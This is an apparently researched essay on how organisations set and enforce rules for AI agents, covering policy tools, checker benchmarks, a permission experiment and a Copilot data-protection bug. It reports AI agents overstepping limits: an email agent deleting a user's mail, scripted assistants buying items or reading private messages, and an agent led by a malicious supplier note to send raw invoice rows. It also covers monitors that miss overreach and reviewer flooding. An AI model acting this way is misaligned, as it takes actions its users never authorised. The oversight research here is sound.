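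Yue was not sure she had found the whole cause. Before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed something. Accounts of the damage also differ. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying the agent "deleted her entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. All three accounts seem to depend on what Yue posted.

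The agent later apologised and told Yue it had stored a "hard rule" in its memory to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. Storing the rule there might protect it from the next compaction, but the same model still has to read it and comply. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", but a lack of technical skill doesn't explain it. She knows far more about AI than most operators, and she had tested the rule before relying on it.

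### Cisco's Policy Studio

Cisco sells a separate checker together with Policy Studio, an assistant that helps a policy owner produce the rule. In Cisco's example, a retail bank's chatbot can explain how a 401(k), an American retirement account, works. But it might not be allowed to tell a customer whether to move her savings into index funds, because US financial rules could treat the answer as personal investment advice. The policy owner has to decide where education stops and advice begins. Cisco objects that other tools, such as dropdown menus and blank text boxes, require the owner to write the rule before making that decision.

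Policy Studio drafts a policy and then questions the owner about it. Some questions are about gaps in the text. In Cisco's illustration, the draft prohibits recommendations but doesn't cover hypothetical phrasing such as "if you were investing in bonds today", and the owner can agree that this is a gap, disagree or dismiss the point. Other questions come from running the draft on the bank's real customer chats and grouping its decisions by the reasoning behind them. One group in the illustration contains 31 replies that compare past returns on different investments, which the draft allowed although they steer the customer towards one choice. The assistant rewrites the policy after each answer.

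Cisco claims of policy owners that "the rule that runs in production is the rule they wrote". The finished document is what runs, because the checking model reads it directly, so there is no second version in code that could differ from it the way the airline's check differed from its policy on delayed flights. The claim that the owners wrote the rule is much less convincing, since their part is to answer questions. Cisco explains in the same announcement that Policy Studio writes the text, and that writing a policy precise enough to enforce at scale is more than an unassisted person can reasonably do.

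Cisco modelled these documents on its own policies for common risks, which run to more than 300 lines for each technique they cover. If a bank's policy grows to a similar length, a compliance officer could understand every line and still not see how line 40 affects line 260. She could at least discuss the policy with her legal department, which would be hard to do with a page of Dogwood.

Answering by group saves a lot of work. According to Cisco, a policy that involves ten distinct decisions takes about ten answers, whether the bank brings seventy chats or seventy thousand. But a wrong answer can also affect the whole group. The 31 replies already carry the label "FN", for false negative, when the owner first sees them, so she sees the assistant's classification before making her own. Some of those customers may have only asked which type of fund has performed better, which the bank is free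 to tell them. One click on "Agree" could block those answers too. The owner can open the conversations before deciding, but she doesn't have to.

Cisco publishes no accuracy figure for Policy Studio, but it reports that its own long policies are precise enough for several leading models to reach the same decision on the same input. That is useful evidence of consistency, although the models can all misread a policy in the same way.

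### A classifier trained from a sentence

Optimizely's *Input guardrails overview* describes a different use of plain language. Administrators of Opal, the company's agent platform, write a rule in prose, and the software splits it into at most five simpler rules. It then generates example messages and uses them to train a classifier, a model that learns from examples which messages to allow and which to block. The classifier enforces what it learned from those examples, so they matter at least as much as the rule the administrator wrote.

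Administrators can read and edit the examples before training. Afterwards, they can try sample messages and set the sensitivity to high, medium or low. This suits people who recognise a violation more easily than they can define one. For example, a banker may struggle to define investment advice but easily pick out messages that ask for it.

Cisco objects to building rules from labelled examples because owners work out what they mean as they label. The early labels then reflect a view the owner has since abandoned, and a system trained on those labels learns the inconsistency. The objection is plausible, though Cisco offers no measurements to support it. It applies less to Optimizely, whose software generates the examples, but those examples reflect the software's interpretation of the rule. If the software interpreted "advice" as only explicit recommendations, no example would compare past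 returns, and the administrator would have to notice that such an example was missing. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's pipeline had the same weakness when it wrote its own tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It is unclear whether examples that a model generates from one sentence come close to that quality.

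Optimizely's guardrail checks what people ask for, so it would miss an agent that receives a proper request and then carries it out badly. The guardrail also fails open, so a message goes through if the classifier breaks down. That is sensible for keeping a marketing chatbot on topic, but a company whose agent pays refunds would probably want messages blocked when the classifier fails.

### How accurately models apply a policy

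Several research groups have built tests in which the policy changes from case to case. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) introduced the DynaGuard family of checkers and DynaBench, a set of test conversations. Feng, Ding and colleagues built AdaptiveSafety, whose 1,000 test cases mostly concern agents at work under policies of one to 100 rules. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,000 conversations, each with three policies. In the first policy, every rule stands alone. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third restates such rules in invented terms that the checker has to learn from the policy.

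| Test | What the checker has to get right | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal set | The label under every one of several policies | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 46.3%; gpt-5-thinking 43.2% |
| DynaBench | Whether a conversation breaks the policy | DynaGuard-8B 80.1%; AdaGuard-4B 71.8% |
| AdaptiveSafety | Whether the recorded behaviour breaks the policy | DynaGuard-8B 64.1%; AdaGuard-4B 89.3% |
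| SafePyramid, separate rules | Exactly which of about 16 rules a conversation breaks | GPT-5.5 54.0%; gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 38.6% |
| SafePyramid, with exceptions | Exactly which of about 29 rules | GPT-5.5 35.3%; gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 2.0% |
| SafePyramid, invented terms | Exactly which of about 33 rules | GPT-5.5 12.9%; gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 0.2% |

DynaGuard-8B and AdaGuard-4B each do best on the test their own makers built. DynaGuard-8B scores 16 points lower on AdaptiveSafety than on DynaBench, and AdaGuard-4B scores more than 17 points lower on DynaBench than on AdaptiveSafety. A bank's policy is unfamiliar to both models, so each model's lower score is probably the better guide to how well it would apply that policy.

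The 64.1% score is only modestly better than guessing. The figures that Feng, Ding and colleagues report imply that about half of the AdaptiveSafety cases break the policy, so guessing would score about 50%. They also imply that DynaGuard-8B missed 27% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 45% of the cases that complied. A refund desk could not operate if its checker stopped nearly half of its proper refunds.

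GPT-5.5's scores on SafePyramid are less bad than they look, because misjudging a single rule fails the whole case. A checker that judged each rule correctly slightly more than 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 rules right in about 54% of cases and all 29 in about 33%, which is close to GPT-5.5's results. The longer list of rules may therefore account for most of GPT-5.5's drop between the first two levels, though Zhang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that exceptions and conditions are hard.

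The same arithmetic doesn't explain how poorly gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did. Its score on separate rules predicts about 18% on the longer list with exceptions, but it scored 2%. When Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time and included the other parts of the policy relevant to that rule, its score rose to 42.3%. A company that uses such a model should consider checking rules one by one. That costs more, since one message may need dozens of checks, and somebody has to work out beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule.

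Zhang and colleagues also examined the models' mistakes. A common one was matching keywords without checking who had said what. GPT-5.5 could treat a statement the chatbot had only quoted or denied as the chatbot's own. When a rule had an exception, models often applied the exception because one phrase seemed to trigger it, and overlooked context that ruled it out. For example, if the airline makes an exception for a death in the family, a passenger who mentions a funeral she attended last year might get a refund.

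These tests use conversations rather than tool calls, and some of the measured errors may come from wrong labels. Models chose the SafePyramid labels by majority vote, and human experts reviewed only random samples, agreeing with more than 90% of the labels they checked. Models do much better on simpler questions. In OpenAI's own tests on two sets of messages with familiar kinds of harmful content, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 82.9% and 79.3% on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

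A model that checks for policy violations may keep enforcing a rule after an operator deletes it. *LPG* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took cases that broke a policy, removed only the broken rules and ran the checker again. DynaGuard-8B correctly changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B may have learned in training what violations usually look like and rely on that more than on the policy it is given. A support manager who lifts a ban on discussing discounts could find that the checker still blocks such discussion, even though her console correctly shows that the rule is gone.

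Reading the model's explanation may not help her find out why. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret.

Reasoning also takes time. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) measures both the speed and the accuracy of checkers on 59,997 pairs of a policy and an agent's record. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal checker examines, and sometimes lets the checker finish after the user has received a response. Late checks are riskier for a bank payment, which may be impossible to recall, than for a harmful post that a platform can still take down.

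### Experts drafting rules in PolicyPad

All these scores are based on a given policy. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) studies the people who write such policies. The policies it covers govern what a chatbot says and are included in the chatbot's instructions.

The researchers first spent 15 weeks, from January to April 2024, observing 19 online workshops where OpenAI worked with nine mental-health experts, eight of them with doctorates, on rules for answering people who ask a chatbot about their mental health. The experts sorted example questions into categories, proposed rules in a shared spreadsheet and voted on them. They had no model that followed their draft rules, so they couldn't see what effect a rule had. One of them said a rule that seemed good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". They could have experimented with a public chatbot, but the researchers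 never saw anyone do so.

The experts also spent a lot of time on the wording of labels. They made better progress when they had example conversations to read. After reading one in which a user mentioned dark thoughts, an expert suggested that the chatbot ask how severe they were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had. Another kept seeing the same error in the chatbot's replies and concluded that it needed a rule.

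Feng, Kuo and colleagues then designed PolicyPad with the same experts. A small group drafts a policy in a shared document, and each member can test it in a private panel. The panel contains example conversations and a model, Llama 3.3 70B, that follows the current draft. An expert can regenerate the model's last reply under the new wording or continue the conversation. Saving the policy regenerates the last reply in every example, so the group can see whether a rule written for one conversation has changed the replies in others.

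A group can also edit the chatbot's reply until the members are satisfied with it. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then proposes a rule that would push the chatbot towards the edited version. Whenever the group saves the policy, the system also automatically checks it against the group's own standards for a good policy, for instance that it should define technical terms.

For the evaluation, the researchers recruited 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, and divided them into eight groups. Five of the mental-health experts had taken part in the earlier workshops. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler tool with the same editor and model but without the built-in examples and automatic suggestions. The groups wrote about tone in one session and firm limits in the other, and the researchers varied the order.

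With PolicyPad, 40 of the groups' statements (51.9%) were new, compared with 10 (18.2%) with the simpler tool. A statement counted as new if its point didn't appear in OpenAI's published rules for its models, Anthropic's constitution for Claude or an earlier set of principles from lawyers. Some of the new rules reflect knowledge that an engineer would be unlikely to have. One legal group wanted the chatbot to answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer, a distinction similar to the one Cisco's bank has to make. A mental-health group wanted crisis contacts to come with very little other text.

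The result is weaker evidence for testing than it first seems. Both tools let the experts test their draft on a model, so the comparison measures what the examples, the suggestions and the other features added. The experts also accepted every suggestion, and one participant reported liking even those that weren't "dead on" because they prompted other ideas, so some of the novelty may have come from o4-mini.

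New rules aren't necessarily better, either. Experts rated another group's policy on whether it covered important considerations and how far they agreed with it. Neither rating differed significantly between the two tools, and the typical rating was 4 out of 5 for both tools. Neither novelty nor a colleague's approval shows whether a model would follow the rules in an untested conversation.

The experts saw their rules take effect in their conversations with the model. One participant objected when the model judged whether a risk was worth taking. With either tool, a group could write a rule against this and check the next reply within seconds. The nine experts in the OpenAI workshops, who used the spreadsheet method, could not check their rules this way for weeks.

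### Cases that authors miss

Concrete cases let experts judge a rule by its results without reading code. In the PolicyPad sessions, however, each group started with five conversations per task and could easily test a rule on the same conversation that had prompted it. Feng, Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that other conversations might have produced other policies. Experts may not raise difficult cases for each other either, since participants rarely challenged each other directly, perhaps out of politeness.

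Real customer chats are a larger source, but Cisco points out that they can't include cases the existing policy prevents. If a bank's chatbot has always refused to discuss bonds, its logs contain no good or bad answers about bonds. An owner who wants to relax the ban can't use those logs to test the new wording.

The errors in SafePyramid suggest that rule authors should also test replies that use the forbidden words but comply with the rule. For example, a checker that matches keywords might block "I can't promise you a refund" because it contains "promise" and "refund". An author who tests only replies that the rule should block would miss this error.

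Feng, Ding and colleagues changed either one fact in the record of an agent's behaviour, such as whether anyone had authorised the action, or one threshold or exception in the policy. A policy owner could do the same without programming. For the airline, the owner could remove Finance's approval from the record of a refund promise, which should change the verdict. She could then reorder the rules, which should leave the verdict unchanged.

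But she will only vary what she thinks could matter. Yue worked on AI safety professionally and still didn't foresee that a bigger inbox would make the agent lose her instruction. A support manager wouldn't think to test a longer conversation unless an engineer had told her that agents compress long ones.

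## An experiment in which 113 people set or approved an agent's permissions

Ting Yan counted how often people stopped a simulated agent from doing something they didn't want, which nobody did for the chatbot rules that experts wrote in the PolicyPad sessions. The agent spends money, sends messages and deletes files. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants set standing rules before the agent started work, while others decided on its actions one at a time. Those with standing rules stopped fewer unwanted actions.

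Yan recruited US residents on 4 and 5 August 2026 through UserTesting, a service that pays people to try out software, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Participants received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. Before collecting the data, Yan publicly registered the outcomes, exclusion criteria and statistical models, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards for its favorable results. Of 121 complete submissions, 113 met the criteria.

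### One day and 18 actions

Every participant supervised the same assistant through the same scripted day. It sorted an inbox, got the participant to the airport and wrapped up the trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read the participant's private messages. The script involved no attacker, so the overreach came from the assistant itself.

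All participants saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including any amount, recipient or data involved. Yan varied how the decisions were made:

- **Approval of every action (34 people).** The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Screening by a model (44 people).** The model Claude Sonnet 5 let eight actions go ahead and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. It could not block anything, so a person still had the last word on each of the seven.
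- **Standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, the participant set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The choices were "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never", with nothing preselected. Five necessary actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

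### Results of the three designs

| | Approval of every action | Screening by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The 39.6% comes from the paper's counts. The 35 people with standing rules faced 245 overreach actions in total, and 97 of those actions did not run. After adjusting for differences between the actions and for their order, Yan estimates that the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than with screening (3.2 to 25.8).

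Making several comparisons increases the likelihood of finding a difference by chance, so Yan also corrected for this. After the correction, the difference between the rules and approval of every action was still statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the difference between the rules and the screening model was not (p = 0.068). There is therefore good evidence that the rules did worse than approval of every action, and weaker evidence that they did worse than the screening model.

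Yan predicted that standing rules would save time and that their outcomes would better match people's earlier preferences. The data supported neither prediction. The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, but the adjusted time saving was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from a saving of 46.3 seconds to a loss of 20.6 seconds.

The paper's totals imply that people spent about 31 seconds setting the four rules and 98 seconds answering prompts. Since they would set the rules only once, a second day like the first might take them 98 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for people who approve everything. Yan likewise expects the savings to build up, but the experiment lasted only one simulated day.

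Participants who approved each action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, and those with a screening model allowed 96.9%, so they did not block more overreach simply by refusing everything. Completion was also high with standing rules, although "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

### Most people chose "ask"

The 35 people in the third group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the people chose "ask" for all four categories, so they decided nothing in advance.

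The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 and denied 66. The "allow" rules let another 15 run automatically, and the "never" rules blocked 31. In total, 148 overreach actions ran, and participants had personally approved 90% of them.

The software applied each rule exactly as the participant had set it. But most of the written rules left the decision for later, and when participants had to decide, they tended to say yes. They approved the same requests more often than participants in the other two groups did.

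| Overreach action | Approved when people decided on every action | Approved after screening | Approved after an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
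| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column partly reflects who answered. People who had banned access to private information never saw a request to read their messages, so the strictest people are missing from that row. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% covers everyone in the group, including those who chose "never".

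Tiredness is an unlikely explanation too, since people with standing rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything. Perhaps people who have chosen "Ask me first" feel they have already taken precautions, so they relax when the agent asks. The experiment can't test this, and Yan does not claim to know the reason.

Choosing "ask" was sensible because the participants didn't know what the assistant would try to do, and most categories contained both useful and unwanted actions. Banning all spending, for instance, would have blocked the ride to the airport. But both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Even there, 23 people chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and two chose "allow".

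People also often didn't turn their firm opinions into rules. Before the day began, Yan asked them about two examples from each category. In 22 cases, a participant answered "automatically" to both examples or "never" to both, but participants set the matching rule in only 11 of them. Participants later received requests to approve 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24.

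*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) found a similar preference for the middle option in a different setting. Over 392 trials, people rejected the AI's help in 29.1%, delegated fully in 12.2% and chose to verify its work in 58.7%, which helps only if they catch the errors. Even when they reported high trust in the system, they kept some control 79.3% of the time.

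Participants in Yan's experiment felt equally in control under all three designs. Their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty and understanding did not differ reliably between standing rules and either alternative. A company's staff could therefore rate a policy console's setup highly in a survey even if it stops less than the setup it replaced.

### What could explain the difference

The comparison with screening depends on how good the screening model is, and Yan's missed none of the overreach. Yan generated its decisions once, before the study, and used them for every participant. In ordinary use, such models miss some overreach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions in which the company's coding agent had gone further than the user wanted. The screening model let 17% of them through. When it did, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly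 treated something the user had said as permission. If Yan's model had missed 17% of the overreach, the screening group would have blocked about 45% instead of 53.9%, not far above the result for standing rules.

Assignment to groups was also only partly random. Chance had put few people in the standing-rules group, so after the first 100 submissions Yan assigned all newcomers to it, and they made up 19 of its 35 members. When Yan repeated the analysis with only the 94 eligible participants from the first stage, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points compared with approval of every action (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 compared with screening (4.4 to 33.5). The later recruits therefore did not create the result, although the first stage had only 16 people with standing rules.

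The approvals may not have been mistakes. The study counts an action as overreach if the participant's task didn't call for it, even if it does no harm. Calling an airport to confirm a flight is harmless, for example, and nearly everyone allowed it. Leaving that call out raises the share of overreach blocked to about 68%, 60% and 45%, so the gap between the designs remains. But a traveller may want $12 insurance once somebody offers it. Measured against what participants had said they wanted beforehand, standing rules did not differ reliably from screening. The rules were worse at keeping the assistant to its task, but it is much less clear that they left people with outcomes they disliked.

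The participants were also consumers with an imaginary assistant, and no real money or messages were at stake. The same people set the rules and answered the prompts. In a company, a policy owner who chooses "ask" usually hands the decision to somebody else, such as a support worker with a queue of customers, who may not know why the rule exists. That could make approvals even more casual. But a finance clerk who has to sign for each refund has a reason to refuse that Yan's participants lacked. The experiment gives little evidence about which effect would be stronger.

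### How well people answer prompts

An "ask" rule works only if people answer its requests well, and Yan's experiment may overstate how well they do. Seven of the 18 requests in the approval group were overreach, whereas most real prompts are routine. Anthropic's engineers found that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These high rates don't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

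Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known right answer. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's screening model blocked 89% of the same commands.

These numbers come from a company explaining why it was making the screening model the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer would at work. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout. It suggests that an operator who sends every doubtful action to the same person uses up that person's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that, beyond some point, referring more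 actions to a tiring reviewer can reduce safety, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

Some software practitioners report the same habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default. Another 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of using an agent.

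Some users turn off the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, sometimes by switching on a mode that allows everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files. Michael and Roesner note that users can often avoid constant prompts only by relying on a model reviewer they have little control over.

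Better permission prompts help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't see the problem from the request alone.

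The researchers had 80 volunteers judge requests like this one, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
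| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The reader can compare that with her instruction at the top of the screen. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Reorganising the facts may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 points, with an interval that includes zero, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the study. With the best prompt, people took twice as long as with the plain one and still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

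What people are asked to approve may also matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for individual actions. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, though users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising an agent with 48 participants. Plan-based designs were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they were less helpful for stopping such an action once it was visible. This favours making decisions before the agent starts, as a standing rule should do if its author chooses something other than "ask".

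### "Never" by default and narrower rules

A console could set private information to "never" by default and let people change it. If everyone in Yan's group had kept that setting and made the same choices in the other three categories, the rules would have blocked 54% of the overreach, about as much as screening did, without stopping any more of the necessary actions. Yan did not test whether people would keep the default.

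Extending "never" to all four categories would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also six of the 11 necessary ones, including the airport ride and the reply to a dinner invitation. A user would soon switch such rules off. A company might keep them longer, because the person who set them isn't the one they inconvenience.

Narrower categories could avoid this problem if they separated the wanted actions from the unwanted ones. A spending limit would not have worked here. The necessary ride cost $35 and the two unwanted purchases cost $12 and $25, so any limit low enough to stop either purchase would also have stopped the ride. A rule about recipients would work better, letting the assistant message people the user had named but never post publicly. Deletion could depend on whether the user can undo it, so that the assistant could move an advertising email to the trash but not permanently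 erase a timesheet.

Companies can set similar limits. An airline could let its agent refund a ticket only to the card used to buy it. The airline can set this rule in advance without knowing which customers will call.

Yan suggests that consoles help people find such rules by showing sample actions that an "ask" rule would send back to them. The software could also detect when someone always approves messages to the same recipient and propose an "allow" rule for that recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may just be tired of clicking. Under Yan's proposal, the user would have to confirm the new rule, which adds another prompt. A support manager could reasonably insist on seeing the approved actions before she accepts a rule based on them.

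### Sorting tools into categories

A "never" rule on deletion works only if the software can identify which tools delete things. In the experiment, Yan assigned the actions to categories by hand, so no sorting errors affected the results. A real console would have to sort hundreds of tools from different suppliers, with technical names that may not reveal what the tools do.

Yan built software for this and tested it separately. The software sits between the agent and its tools. A language model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, then labels what the tool can do, such as read, delete, send or spend. These labels are more detailed than the four categories in the experiment. The software stores them and applies the user's rules to them whenever the agent calls the tool.

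Three people had independently labelled 120 tools. Among the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, the model's main action matched theirs for 90%, but its complete set of labels matched for only 69%. The complete set matters for safety. If a tool mainly edits calendar entries but can also delete them, and the model labels only the editing, a ban on deletion will not cover the tool.

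Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Changing the model's least confident labels to "ask" reduced the share of missed tools to 11%, but caused unnecessary prompts for 7% of the harmless tools. This change could not help much more because only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

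The test set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate on a typical company's tools might be lower. It might also be higher, since Yan did not test tools whose suppliers had described them misleadingly. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs. Storing the first label makes the system consistent, but if that label is wrong, the system keeps the mistake. If a tool that deletes files were mislabelled, an operator who had set deletion to "never" would still see "never" on her screen while the tool went on deleting files.

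Even if the model labelled every tool correctly, its labels would not distinguish between different uses of the same tool. If one airline tool both changes and cancels bookings, a ban on cancelling would also stop the agent from correcting a misspelled name. To allow changes but block cancellations, somebody has to write a rule about the inputs of the call, as with AWS's Cedar rules, or an engineer has to split the tool.

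## Microsoft Copilot and the confidential-email rule it did not apply

For at least two weeks in early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails that companies had put off limits to it, even though their rules against this were switched on. Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that the employee can open. Microsoft's software failed to apply the rule in two mail folders, although nobody had mistranslated the rule or chosen the wrong setting.

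### How the rule should work

A company marks its emails and files with sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential" or "Personal". An administrator can then create a data-loss-prevention (DLP) rule, without writing code, to keep items with a chosen label out of Copilot's answers. In Purview, Microsoft's compliance console, she selects Copilot as the place where the rule applies, picks the labels and chooses the action "Prevent Copilot from processing content". Compliance administrators, security staff and IT staff can all create these rules. Microsoft also offers a one-click version that starts in simulation (log-only) mode.

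Suppose a company lawyer writes a labelled email about a planned takeover and later asks Copilot how the takeover is going. Copilot may list the email among its sources, but it should not open the email or use its content.

The label doesn't show employees the rule's limits. The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025, and changes to it can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Taken literally, "sent" excludes drafts, though Microsoft later treated drafts as part of the fault. The email rule was also fairly new, as Microsoft (2025) announced it in June 2025 and planned the general release for August.

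### From the first reports to public confirmation

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February, attributing the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders seemed unaffected. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft as acknowledging that the emails had a label and that "a DLP policy is configured", so Microsoft was not blaming its customers' settings.

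The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* draws on a log of Microsoft's alerts, which shows that Microsoft found the code issue and began deploying a patch within three hours of recording the problem on 3 February. The patch reached customers in stages, and Microsoft was still monitoring its progress on 19 February. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* dates the start of the fix to 10 February and suggests that Microsoft hurried only once the press took notice. But the log shows that Microsoft began patching two weeks before the press reports. The 13 days between the first customer reports and the advisory are harder to excuse.

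In its first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages". A compliance officer might not have connected this with her rule. Microsoft also classed the problem as an advisory, a category that usually indicates limited impact, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. The fault became widely known on 18 February, when the news site BleepingComputer reported it and Microsoft's acknowledgement. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* dates the first public attention to that day.

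Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations or users the fault affected. TechInformed found that the public copies of Microsoft's incident feed also omitted how many emails Copilot had processed and when the defect entered the software. Microsoft's alerts eventually listed 21 January as the start date, but customers also first reported the fault that day, and The Stack could not establish whether a faulty update went out then. If there was no such update, the fault may have existed since the email rule was introduced.

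### Limiting the person and limiting the assistant

Microsoft told several news outlets that the fault had not given anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see. It said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails.

The first point limits the harm. According to Microsoft, the user had written the emails herself and kept them in her own folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that Copilot could presumably read whole threads in those folders, including other people's messages, but the user could read those too.

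Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, calls this reply irrelevant because companies had set the rule to restrict the AI, regardless of what the user was allowed to read. He is chief strategy officer at Kiteworks, which sells a competing control, but Microsoft's own documentation supports him. According to that documentation, Copilot can draw only on items the user has permission to open, and a DLP rule can then exclude some of those items, so any email the rule excludes is one the user could already read. Microsoft's reply shows that the permission check worked, but the companies were complaining about the DLP rule.

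A company can have good reasons to keep an assistant away from emails that its staff are allowed to read. An employee might paste Copilot's summary into a document for colleagues who never had access to the original. Summaries also create more copies of the content, because Microsoft stores Copilot's prompts and responses. Administrators can search these, according to CPO Magazine.

Other policies may depend on the rule. An NHS policy tells staff in the UK's public health service that Copilot can access everything they have permission to view except what they label "Official Sensitive", so they should label sensitive information. An employee who did so would have had no reason to suspect that Copilot could read the labelled emails in her Sent Items folder. Freestone reports that the NHS flagged the fault internally, though it isn't clear how many of its emails Copilot processed.

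Microsoft was right that the policies remained intact, in that nobody had changed or deleted them. The failure came when Copilot should have applied them to a live request, which is the fourth of the five stages between the intention behind a rule and the record of what happened.

### What an administrator could see

An administrator who opened Purview during those weeks would have found the correct rule switched on for the correct label, so rereading the rule could not have revealed the fault. Tony Redmond, who leads the Microsoft 365 for IT Pros team and writes about this software for a living, didn't notice that he was affected until a reader left a comment on his site. By the time he ran a test, the fix had already arrived.

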